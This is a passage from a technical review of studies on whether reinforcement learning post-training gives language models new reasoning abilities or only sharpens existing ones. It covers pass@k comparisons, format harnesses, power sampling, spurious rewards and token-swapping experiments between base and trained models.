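At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Post-training did not necessarily make tasks unsolvable in all 36, because the tax can also be positive when the post-trained model just needs fewer retries. Suppose a base model solves every task with probability 0.05 per attempt and its post-trained version with probability 0.5. Both solve practically everything within 128 attempts, yet the tax is 0.14. In another of Oh and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on a box-pushing puzzle cut pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%, yet the tax was only 0.094. Oh and colleagues discuss both causes and report them separately, but the tax is easy to misread without pass@K beside it.

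These results also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. The developers have not fully disclosed how they post-trained these models, and the recipes probably combine several methods. Oh and colleagues switched off thinking mode in the models that had it. When they switched it on for two models, the post-trained versions improved, but the base models still caught up at large k.

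### When the wrong format looks like missing ability

A base model has never learned the special tokens and layout that agent benchmarks expect. Oh and colleagues therefore wrote a harness, a small program that translates between the benchmark and plain text. It lists the available tools and explains how to write a tool call, but includes no solved tasks. It also stops the model when the model starts writing the tool's reply itself. They tested eight base models with the harness and, for comparison, with the chat format of their post-trained versions instead.

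| Average of eight base models | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, pass@1 | 5.59% | 15.63% |
| BFCL, pass@32 | 15.19% | 49.13% |
| WebShop, pass@32 | 39.48% | 49.15% |
| ACEBench, pass@32 | 89.25% | 87.69% |

On BFCL, six of the eight models solved nothing without the harness. One of them, gemma-4-31B, solved 86.5% of tasks within 32 attempts with the harness, slightly more than the 83.0% its post-trained version solved. Testing it only in the chat format would have wrongly suggested that post-training created its ability to use tools. The harness supplies the format for pass@k without changing the weights, as a prompted reference does for KL.

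The harness lowered the BFCL score of one of the two Qwen3.5 models, which could already write valid tool calls. It also cut the post-trained models' average pass@32 on that benchmark from 61.9% to 37.1%, so Oh and colleagues tested each kind of model in the format that suited it. This seems the fairest choice, though it means the models in each pair differ in prompts as well as weights.

Format can hide ability in mathematics too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the original model solved 23.5% of them on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. A further 2,000 training steps brought a modest gain in reasoning, with accuracy under lenient marking rising from 30.0% to 40.8%,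 but training had a much larger effect on format.

### Lucky answers and the choice of k

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 12% chance of reaching the right answer within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Some researchers argue that many of the base model's successes with many attempts are such guesses, and that the trained model still does better when those are excluded.

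Wu and colleagues found some support for this. In their run of 13,312 attempts, the model produced correct answers to further problems, but GPT-5, which they used to check the reasoning, rejected all of them. But when Yue and colleagues read solutions, as described earlier, they found sound reasoning behind most of the hardest problems that the base model solved. They also removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. The same pattern appears in programming tests and agent tasks, which are much harder to pass by guessing. Lucky answers therefore probably explain some of the base model's lead in mathematics, but not all of it.

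A more basic difficulty is that whether a behaviour counts as new depends on k, the number of attempts, just as accessible support does in general. A run of failures also sets only a loose upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails all of 1,024 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate is below that limit and training then makes the model succeed every time, the KL on that prompt must be at least 5.8 nats, but the model could already have been succeeding once in a thousand attempts before training.

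Averages over many problems hide gains and losses on individual ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RLVR, but the average did not show this because the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes would happen by chance. A model with a success rate of one in 500 fails 256 attempts in a row 60% of the time, and a second batch from the same model would then often include a success. A second experiment avoids this problem. Training only on prompts where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 over the whole benchmark above the starting model's.

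### Problems that only the trained model solves

In some experiments, the trained model outperforms the base model at every k tested. *ProRL* (2025) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that very long reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems the base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. With natural-language problems, it is hard to tell whether the base model had already seen a similar solution.

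Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide stronger evidence because they controlled everything the model had seen. They invented a grammar in which certain strings of letters can be replaced by a single letter, and trained a small model from scratch on single steps, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". They then trained it to reduce long strings to a target letter, rewarding it only when it reached the target in the right format. In this second stage, 40% of the problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the 256-token limit.

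The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step against the grammar and found that the model had developed new, valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two steps above. The model kept using these shortcuts, and midway through training they became more common than single steps.

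Fine-tuning the same pretrained model only on its own successful attempts improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. That method trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

The central result also held for Qwen3-4B, which Abdulsalam and colleagues trained to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model produced valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before, and it applied them to new variables. Each shortcut combines steps the model could already perform, and the token limit makes shortcuts necessary. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can combine existing steps into new procedures, but it does not show that reinforcement learning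 can teach steps the model lacks.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a similar conclusion with functions that transform strings. Their model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function after another, including in unseen combinations and in longer chains than it had practised, while next-token training on the same data did not. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the base model catches up at large k only on tasks where it already did well, and so that earlier studies used tasks that could not reveal new skills.

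Later results are mixed. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model chains of algebra problems whose parts it could already solve. Reinforcement learning extended its ability to chains of three to five parts if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement otherwise. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely carried over to problems that combine them. This partly agrees with Yuan and colleagues, who also found that training on single skills was not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

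*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) suggests a limit on the new behaviour that training can produce. Its models learned to write simulation programs that they had almost always failed to write before, and they could combine these skills. But their success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests reconciling these findings by asking whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable. If it knows the steps but rarely or never combines them, training may teach a new combination, but only if a complete solution turns up often enough to earn a reward. If it lacks the steps, it needs other training first. In tests on three small models, some that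 had mastered every step never produced a full solution, so they learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps.

The need for an occasional success also explains why ordinary RLVR often fails to extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempt gives the model no successful reasoning to reinforce. Progress on such problems has to come from training on easier ones, as it did for Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose two hardest groups of problems were harder than anything in the training set.

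### Training for success within k attempts

Changes to training can reduce the fall in pass@k. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that training again on past successful attempts better preserves the number of problems a model can solve at large k. Oh and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature on hard training prompts and a lower one on easy prompts. On the box-pushing puzzle, this raised pass@1 after PPO from 46.5% to 61.1% and pass@128 from 55.0% to 69.7%, closer to the original 76.6%.

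Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain what happens if the reward itself is pass@k. They show that the ideal result is the same as for ordinary KL-penalised training with a different penalty on each prompt:

β_eff = β / [k(1 − s)^(k−1)]

where s is the ideal model's success rate on that prompt. When s is high, another success hardly improves the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the penalty becomes strong and the model stays close to the reference. The table shows the ideal success rates, and the KL on each prompt, for β = 0.5.

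| Reference model's success rate | After ordinary training | After training for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% (0.33 nats) | 61% (0.03 nats) |
| 1% | 7% (0.08 nats) | 24% (0.57 nats) |

Under ordinary training, about four fifths of the KL comes from making the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve half the time. When the model is trained for pass@4 instead, nearly all of the KL comes from the problem it had rarely solved before.

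Matrenok and colleagues tested this by training a supervised fine-tuned OLMo-3 model and Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics. They tested both on the 2026 AIME, which took place after the models were released. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training for pass@2 or pass@4 usually gave a smaller gain than ordinary training on the first attempt, but it gave a larger gain when more attempts were allowed. On hard programming problems, the model without this training eventually matched the ordinary version as attempts increased, while the versions trained for several attempts kept more of their advantage.

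Matrenok and colleagues' method needs only one new response per prompt at each step, after an initial round of sampling to estimate how hard each prompt is. It lets developers set how much to sharpen. Matrenok and colleagues do not treat a lasting lead at large k as proof of new reasoning strategies, since the starting model might produce the same solutions too rarely for the test to detect.

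## Reproducing the gains by sharpening alone

Sharpening uses a model's own probabilities and no information about which answers are correct. If it raises test scores as much as reinforcement learning does, those scores are not evidence that reinforcement learning added new content. If a well-implemented sharpening method falls short, the task reward must have added something, though not necessarily new behaviour, because a reward can also select existing behaviours that were less likely under the original model.

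Suppose a reference model answers a problem with 12 with probability 50%, 15 with probability 30%, and each of two other numbers with probability 10%, always in the same words. The correct answer is 15. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them lowers the chance of a correct answer to 25%, and stronger sharpening pushes it towards zero. Training with a reward for correct answers can raise it to 100%, at a KL of 1.2 nats. Sharpening can't reproduce this gain, even though the model already gave the correct answer 30% of the time.

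A tie between the sharpened base model and the post-trained model is also inconclusive, because two models can solve the same share of problems in different ways. It removes one reason to think post-training added new content, but doesn't rule it out.

### Power sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du tried to match reinforcement learning without any training. Their method, power sampling, applies the rewriting procedure described earlier with α = 4. It builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens:

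1. The model extends the text by one block at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The model rewrites the text from a random position, which may lie in an earlier block, to the end of the current one.
3. The sampler accepts the rewrite with probability min(1, [q(new)/q(old)]^α × g(old)/g(new)), where g is the probability that the rewriting procedure would produce that version from the other one.
4. After ten such attempts, the sampler moves on to the next block, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

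Suppose a rewrite is 1 nat less likely than the old text under the reference model, and the procedure is equally likely to produce either version. The sampler then accepts the rewrite with probability exp(−4), or about 2%. On competition mathematics, the method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a programming test and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions.

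| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unsharpened | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsharpened | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

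On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain in both models, and a low temperature alone recovered more than half. Power sampling also beat GRPO on programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. With several attempts per problem, power sampling solved more of MATH-500 than the GRPO model did. Karan and Du report an even larger lead on programming for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the result is weak evidence about how power sampling compares with successful reinforcement learning.

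These gains may not come from the tempered distribution itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that as α rises, the sampler accepts almost only more likely text, then gets stuck. They also examined Power-SMC, a faster method that generates 64 responses in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the highest weights. By the end, the 64 responses shared only six distinct beginnings. A much cruder method generated 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH-500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC.

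Talwar and colleagues then trained models directly towards the tempered distribution, using the log-probability reward described earlier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH-500, more than with any other method they tried. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into very short answers. The samplers apparently avoid this because they never get close to the tempered distribution. That weakens the case for the tempered distribution as a goal. It matters less for the question of new content, because choosing likely text also uses no information about correctness.

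### Minimising entropy

Entropy minimisation trains a model to be more certain at each token of its own responses. The objective doesn't specify which token to favour, but training starts from the reference model's preferences and so mostly reinforces them. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a single problem and ten training steps.

| Starting model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Average of six tests, before and after |
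|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0% | 78.8% | 29.2%, 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 67.4% | 37.3%, 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 42.6% | 32.0%, 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0% | 76.4% | 50.3%, 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (already trained with RL) | 76.8% | 73.0% | 49.3%, 44.5% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method matched RLVR trained on 1,200 problems, which scored 78.6% on MATH-500. It had little effect on already post-trained models or harmed them, and its results on Llama were mixed. Even where it helped, accuracy peaked at about step ten and then declined while entropy kept falling, so making a model more certain does not in itself make it more accurate.

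The training needs no answers, but the experiment still used some information about correctness. Gao and colleagues chose a problem that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which they could only know by checking its answers. They also report peak performance, and average scores differed by as much as a factor of two between random seeds. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers.

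### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the usual reinforcement learning procedure and replaced the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
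| Those matching a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. A reward for matching a wrong answer still carries some, because the wrong answer can be close to the right one and a model usually has to produce a readable solution to match it.

GRPO scores outputs relative to each other, so random rewards should not push the model in any particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the update limit described earlier, which favours outputs that are already common. When they removed the limit, runs got better or worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares the effect to entropy minimisation, because the updates mainly change entropy.

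Before training with random rewards, this model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. The training raised the share with code to 95.6%, which requires at least 0.28 nats of KL. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain. A prompt that made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

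The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random and incorrect rewards also failed to help most of the Llama and OLMo2 models that Shao and colleagues tested. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task. That model almost never used code before or after training, so code cannot fully explain the gains.

Another possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ended, training with the rewards other than the true one changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

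Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised problems do not explain everything. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses with the same random rewards. One was from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mix of text. The later checkpoint gained more, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned. But the average gains were modest. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained a mean of 4.5 points across 16 runs, though the best run took it from 13.5% to 80.0%.

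### How much is format repair

Some of these gains come from starting scores that were too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models, so training partly restored the accuracy lost to the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Changing the prompt, without changing the weights, therefore produced two thirds of the gain from training with true rewards.

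The scoring program can also create an apparent gain if it misses answers written outside a particular place. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored model outputs with a program that accepts an answer either in the box or in the surrounding text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four 7-billion-parameter models had appeared to gain an average of 22.5 points from RLVR. With the new scoring, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models wrote their answers. For a 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from answer placement.

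On MATH-500, Lyu found almost no such effect with programs that read only the box, because both base and trained models already put nearly all their answers there. So the 13.8 points gained from rewarding the box did not come only from moving the answer. Shao and colleagues found that this reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they withheld it from responses containing Python. The benefit seems to have depended on the model using code more often, which is a change of method, but to one it already used.

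### Four objectives in one framework

The studies above differ in their models, prompts and training procedures. Mittal and colleagues compared four objectives more cleanly by using the same reinforcement learning procedure for each.

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty measured from | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correct answer | None | A model that is always correct |
| Tilted sampling | Correct answer | Tempered starting model | q(y)^α exp(r(y)/β), rescaled |
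| Likelihood | log q(y) | None | The starting model's most likely response, every time |
| Tempered sampling | None | Tempered starting model | q(y)^α, rescaled |

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a separate set of mathematics problems. They also tested power sampling and beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the two smaller models, and on two AIME contests and the harder HMMT contest for the larger one.

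| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8% | 46.3% | 27.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Beam search | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Likelihood training, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
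| Likelihood training, last checkpoint | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Task reward, last checkpoint | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

On the easier problems, sharpening sometimes did as well as the task reward or better. Beam search beat the task reward for Qwen2.5-3B, and power sampling scored 30.7% on the Minerva benchmark, against 27.2% for the task reward. On the harder contests, sharpening during sampling mostly did worse than no sharpening, and the task reward did better than either on all three. Combining the task reward with mild sharpening sometimes gave slightly better results than the task reward alone.

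The poor results for power sampling may be partly due to the sampler. At α = 1 it should match ordinary sampling, but it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, where ordinary sampling scored 29.5%, and 47.7% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, where ordinary sampling scored 58.3%. Raising α from 1 to 4 improved the sampler's results on all three hard contests. Training the 4B model towards a mildly tempered distribution, with α = 1.25 and no task reward, also beat ordinary sampling. The last checkpoint scored 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT, close to the 16.6% that training with the task reward reached on HMMT. Sharpening can therefore help on hard problems too, but training with the task reward still did better.

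### Why likelihood training collapses

Likelihood training first improved accuracy and then ruined it, even though the likelihood kept rising. The problem was the training target, because the likelihood of a whole response tends to be higher for short text. Suppose a 20-token guess has a probability of 0.9 at each token, and a 300-token solution has 0.99. The solution is more certain at every step, yet the guess is 2.5 times as likely overall. Tempering with α = 4 makes it 38 times as likely.

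Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing the response length during training. The model always wrote up to the token limit, and the likelihood covered every token, including those after the first end token, so the model could no longer raise the likelihood by stopping early. In testing, responses still ended at the first end token.

| Last checkpoint, MATH-500 | Length free | Length fixed |
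|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, likelihood | 19.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, task reward | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, likelihood | 1.9% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, task reward | 51.5% | 50.6% |

Fixing the length prevented the collapse and made little difference to training on the task reward. Likelihood training then beat ordinary sampling by 1.7 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama, but training on the task reward still produced much larger gains. The length bias therefore explains the collapse but not all of the task reward's advantage.

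### What changes with a true base model

Mittal and colleagues started with three models that were already instruction-tuned, so their results show what further training adds and probably understate how much sharpening can improve a base model. When Talwar and colleagues tested Power-SMC on MATH-500, it raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's score from 39.0% to 70.6%, but the instruction-tuned version's score only from 73.1% to 76.9%.

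*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested power sampling on base models. On MATH-500, it added 2.35 to 3.50 points across three models, while reinforcement learning added about 13. The baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens each token choice, so the gains from power sampling are not directly comparable with the much larger ones Karan and Du found. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. It solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

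On AIME problems, power sampling did not consistently improve results, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 19.3% across 120 AIME problems. The base model had solved 30.0% of them at least once in 16 attempts, so much of this gain could have come from making correct but uncommon solutions more frequent.

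## Swapping token choices between the two models

As earlier examples showed, a harmless change of wording and a change that alters the answer can produce the same KL at a token. Researchers can tell these apart by having the two models write one response together. One model writes most of the tokens, the other supplies a few at chosen positions, and a program checks whether the final answer is still correct.

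### How cross-sampling works

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team calls this test cross-sampling in *Sparse but Critical*. In the forward version, the base model writes by default:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far, and each computes its next-token distribution.
2. If the JS divergence between the two distributions is at or below a threshold, the base model picks the next token.
3. If the divergence is above the threshold, the RL-trained model picks it.
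4. Both models read the extended text, and the steps repeat until the response ends.

In the reverse version, the RL model generates tokens by default, and the base model supplies the token wherever the divergence is above the threshold. The team also ran both versions with a cap on the number of swaps, after which the default model generated the rest of the response.

### A few percent of the tokens

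The team studied two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL uses GRPO with fairly tight limits on each update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. On the RL models' own responses to AIME 2024, the divergence from the base model was close to zero at over 83% of token positions for DAPO and over 98% for SimpleRL.

This measurement misses some sharpening because the team compared only the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to reach 70% of the total probability. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the RL model gives it 0.99, it is the only token kept for either model. The measured divergence is then zero, although the per-token KL is about 0.24 nats. The changes were still sparse when the team repeated the measurement with estimated full distributions.

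Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses also had scattered peaks.

At clearly divergent positions, the RL models' first choice matched the base model's about 30% of the time, and in those cases RL had changed only how certain the model was of that choice. The base model's top three choices included the DAPO model's first choice over 80% of the time and the SimpleRL model's over 90% of the time. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 91.8%, for the most divergent tenth of positions when Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with RLVR on mathematics.

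The table shows the results of swapping tokens at the divergent positions. The counts are averages per response and leave out swaps where both models picked the same token.

| RL model and contest | Default writer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Base | 3.86% (38) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | RL | 5% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
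| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Base | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | RL | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Base | 1.53% (13) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | RL | 4.73% (31) | 12.7% | under 4% |

Swapping fewer than 40 SimpleRL tokens into the base model's output reproduced the whole gain on AIME 2024, and swapping about 30 base-model tokens into SimpleRL's output removed it. Accuracy changed gradually as the cap on swaps rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, so the gain does not depend on a single word.

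### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1 outputs. This SFT model diverged from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and its divergence stayed high throughout the response. It also preferred tokens outside the base model's top three more often. With the same amount of data and number of training steps, SFT changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B about 2.4 times as much as RL did, and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B about seven times as much.

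Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce sparse changes. This is consistent with Huan and colleagues' token counts, although in both studies the SFT examples were in another model's style. The swaps covered only RL models, so they don't show how many of the SFT model's changes affected its answers.

### Words that look interchangeable

The divergent tokens included many function words, as well as reasoning terms and fragments of equations, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. In the reverse swaps, putting the base model's words back lowered accuracy from near 25% to about 8%, which suggests the differences were not only stylistic. Sorting tokens by type would still label much of this as style. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable, and a reader would often consider the two options equivalent.

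A small word can introduce a decision, as "But" introduced a correction in an earlier example. Or the two words may mean the same to a reader, but the model may have learned to continue differently after each. The token itself is then a matter of form, even though it affects the content that follows. The swaps do not show how often each of these happens, but they do show that the type of word is a poor guide to where the models diverge. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions, yet the two models' predictions were close at most of the places where it appeared.

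Two controls show that both the position and the choice of token matter, which counts against the explanation that almost any change to the text could alter the answer. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng et al., 2026) inserted an RL model's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose much more slowly than with chosen positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) kept the chosen positions but inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens. This performed no better than the base model, and often worse.

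Huang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing which tokens to replace. The most efficient rule was to replace a token picked by the base model if the RL model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way matched the RL model's accuracy. Choosing positions by KL took more replacements, and choosing them by the base model's entropy took more still. So the KL at a position is a useful but imperfect guide to how much that position matters for accuracy.

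### Plausible tokens, improbable responses

In the four pairs of models that Akgül and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning (RL) changed the base model's first choice at 1–4% of positions, and the new choice was nearly always in the base model's top five. They conclude that the changed words matter but that, contrary to critics of the style reading, RL selects among paths the base model already has and does not teach new capabilities.

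However, a response made entirely of plausible tokens can still be one that the base model would almost never write. If a solution works only when the model makes a suitable choice at each of several points, the chance of making them all is the product of the chances at each point, as in the earlier 20-step task. The table uses the average numbers of swaps from three of the forward experiments.

| Chance of a suitable choice at each point | 13 points | 38 points | 280 points |
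|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51% | 14% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.8 | 5.5% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 10²⁷ |
| 0.3 | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁴⁶ |

A token with a probability of 0.3 is always among the top three, because at most two others can be more likely. If a solution requires 38 such choices, each would count as a token the base model already favoured. Yet the base model would make all 38 only about once in 10²⁰ attempts, far too rarely for any realistic amount of sampling to find the solution. If training made all 38 choices certain, they would add 46 nats of KL.

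The first row shows why this doesn't prove that RL training creates new solutions. Several wordings may work equally well at a given point. If the suitable ones have a combined probability of 0.95 at each point, the base model gets through all 38 points in about one attempt out of seven, though the RL model's exact words could still be extremely improbable. Counting swaps does not show how many were necessary or how many other words would have worked.

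Rare exceptions could also matter more than the typical swap. At divergent positions, the base model gave a probability below 0.01 to about 5% of the DAPO model's first choices. A response with 100 such positions would have about five of these tokens, and the base model would choose all five less than once in 10 billion attempts. These tokens were almost absent under SimpleRL, which gained much less accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that low-probability tokens are also important during training. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on responses sampled without the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability at each step, final accuracy was substantially lower.

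### Keeping the base model where the two agree

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses a simpler rule with no divergence threshold. At each step, it compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they are the same, the base model samples the next token at temperature 0.6. If they differ, the RL model's most likely token goes into the response. The researchers tested this hybrid on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO.

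The RL model supplied about 4% of the hybrid's tokens. The hybrid's accuracy was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model, so it recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). Where the two models had the same first choice, the hybrid left out any extra certainty that RL training had added. That certainty raises KL, but it seems to have contributed little to accuracy here. This may not hold at a temperature of 1, because the temperature of 0.6 had already sharpened the base model's choices.

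Although only 4% of tokens are swapped, they still add a large KL. At each swap, the hybrid always writes a token that is not the base model's first choice. The base model gives that token a probability of at most one half, so each swap adds at least 0.69 nats. With about 250 swaps per response, the hybrid's KL from the base model is at least 173 nats at the same sampling settings.

The researchers then gave each method more attempts.

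| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, but the hybrid stayed ahead of both. It led the RL model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points, though the second lead is less certain because its interval just includes zero. Changing the RL model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 lowered its pass@256. Generating 92% of responses entirely with the RL model and the rest entirely with the base model gave 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within a response. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with 72.5% for the hybrid, 66.8% for the RL model and 68.3% for the base model.

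These results suggest that the RL model's useful choices can be separated from much of its loss of variety. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. The researchers did not test whether the greater variety caused the hybrid's higher pass@256.

They also measured how much of the gain came from the opening word. Every hybrid response began with "Alright", which is how the RL model usually starts. Forcing the base model to begin with that word alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered about 35% of the gain. The opening cue in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* recovered more of the gain, but on the easier MATH-500 problems. Editing the base model's weights to make the cue more likely gave similar results.

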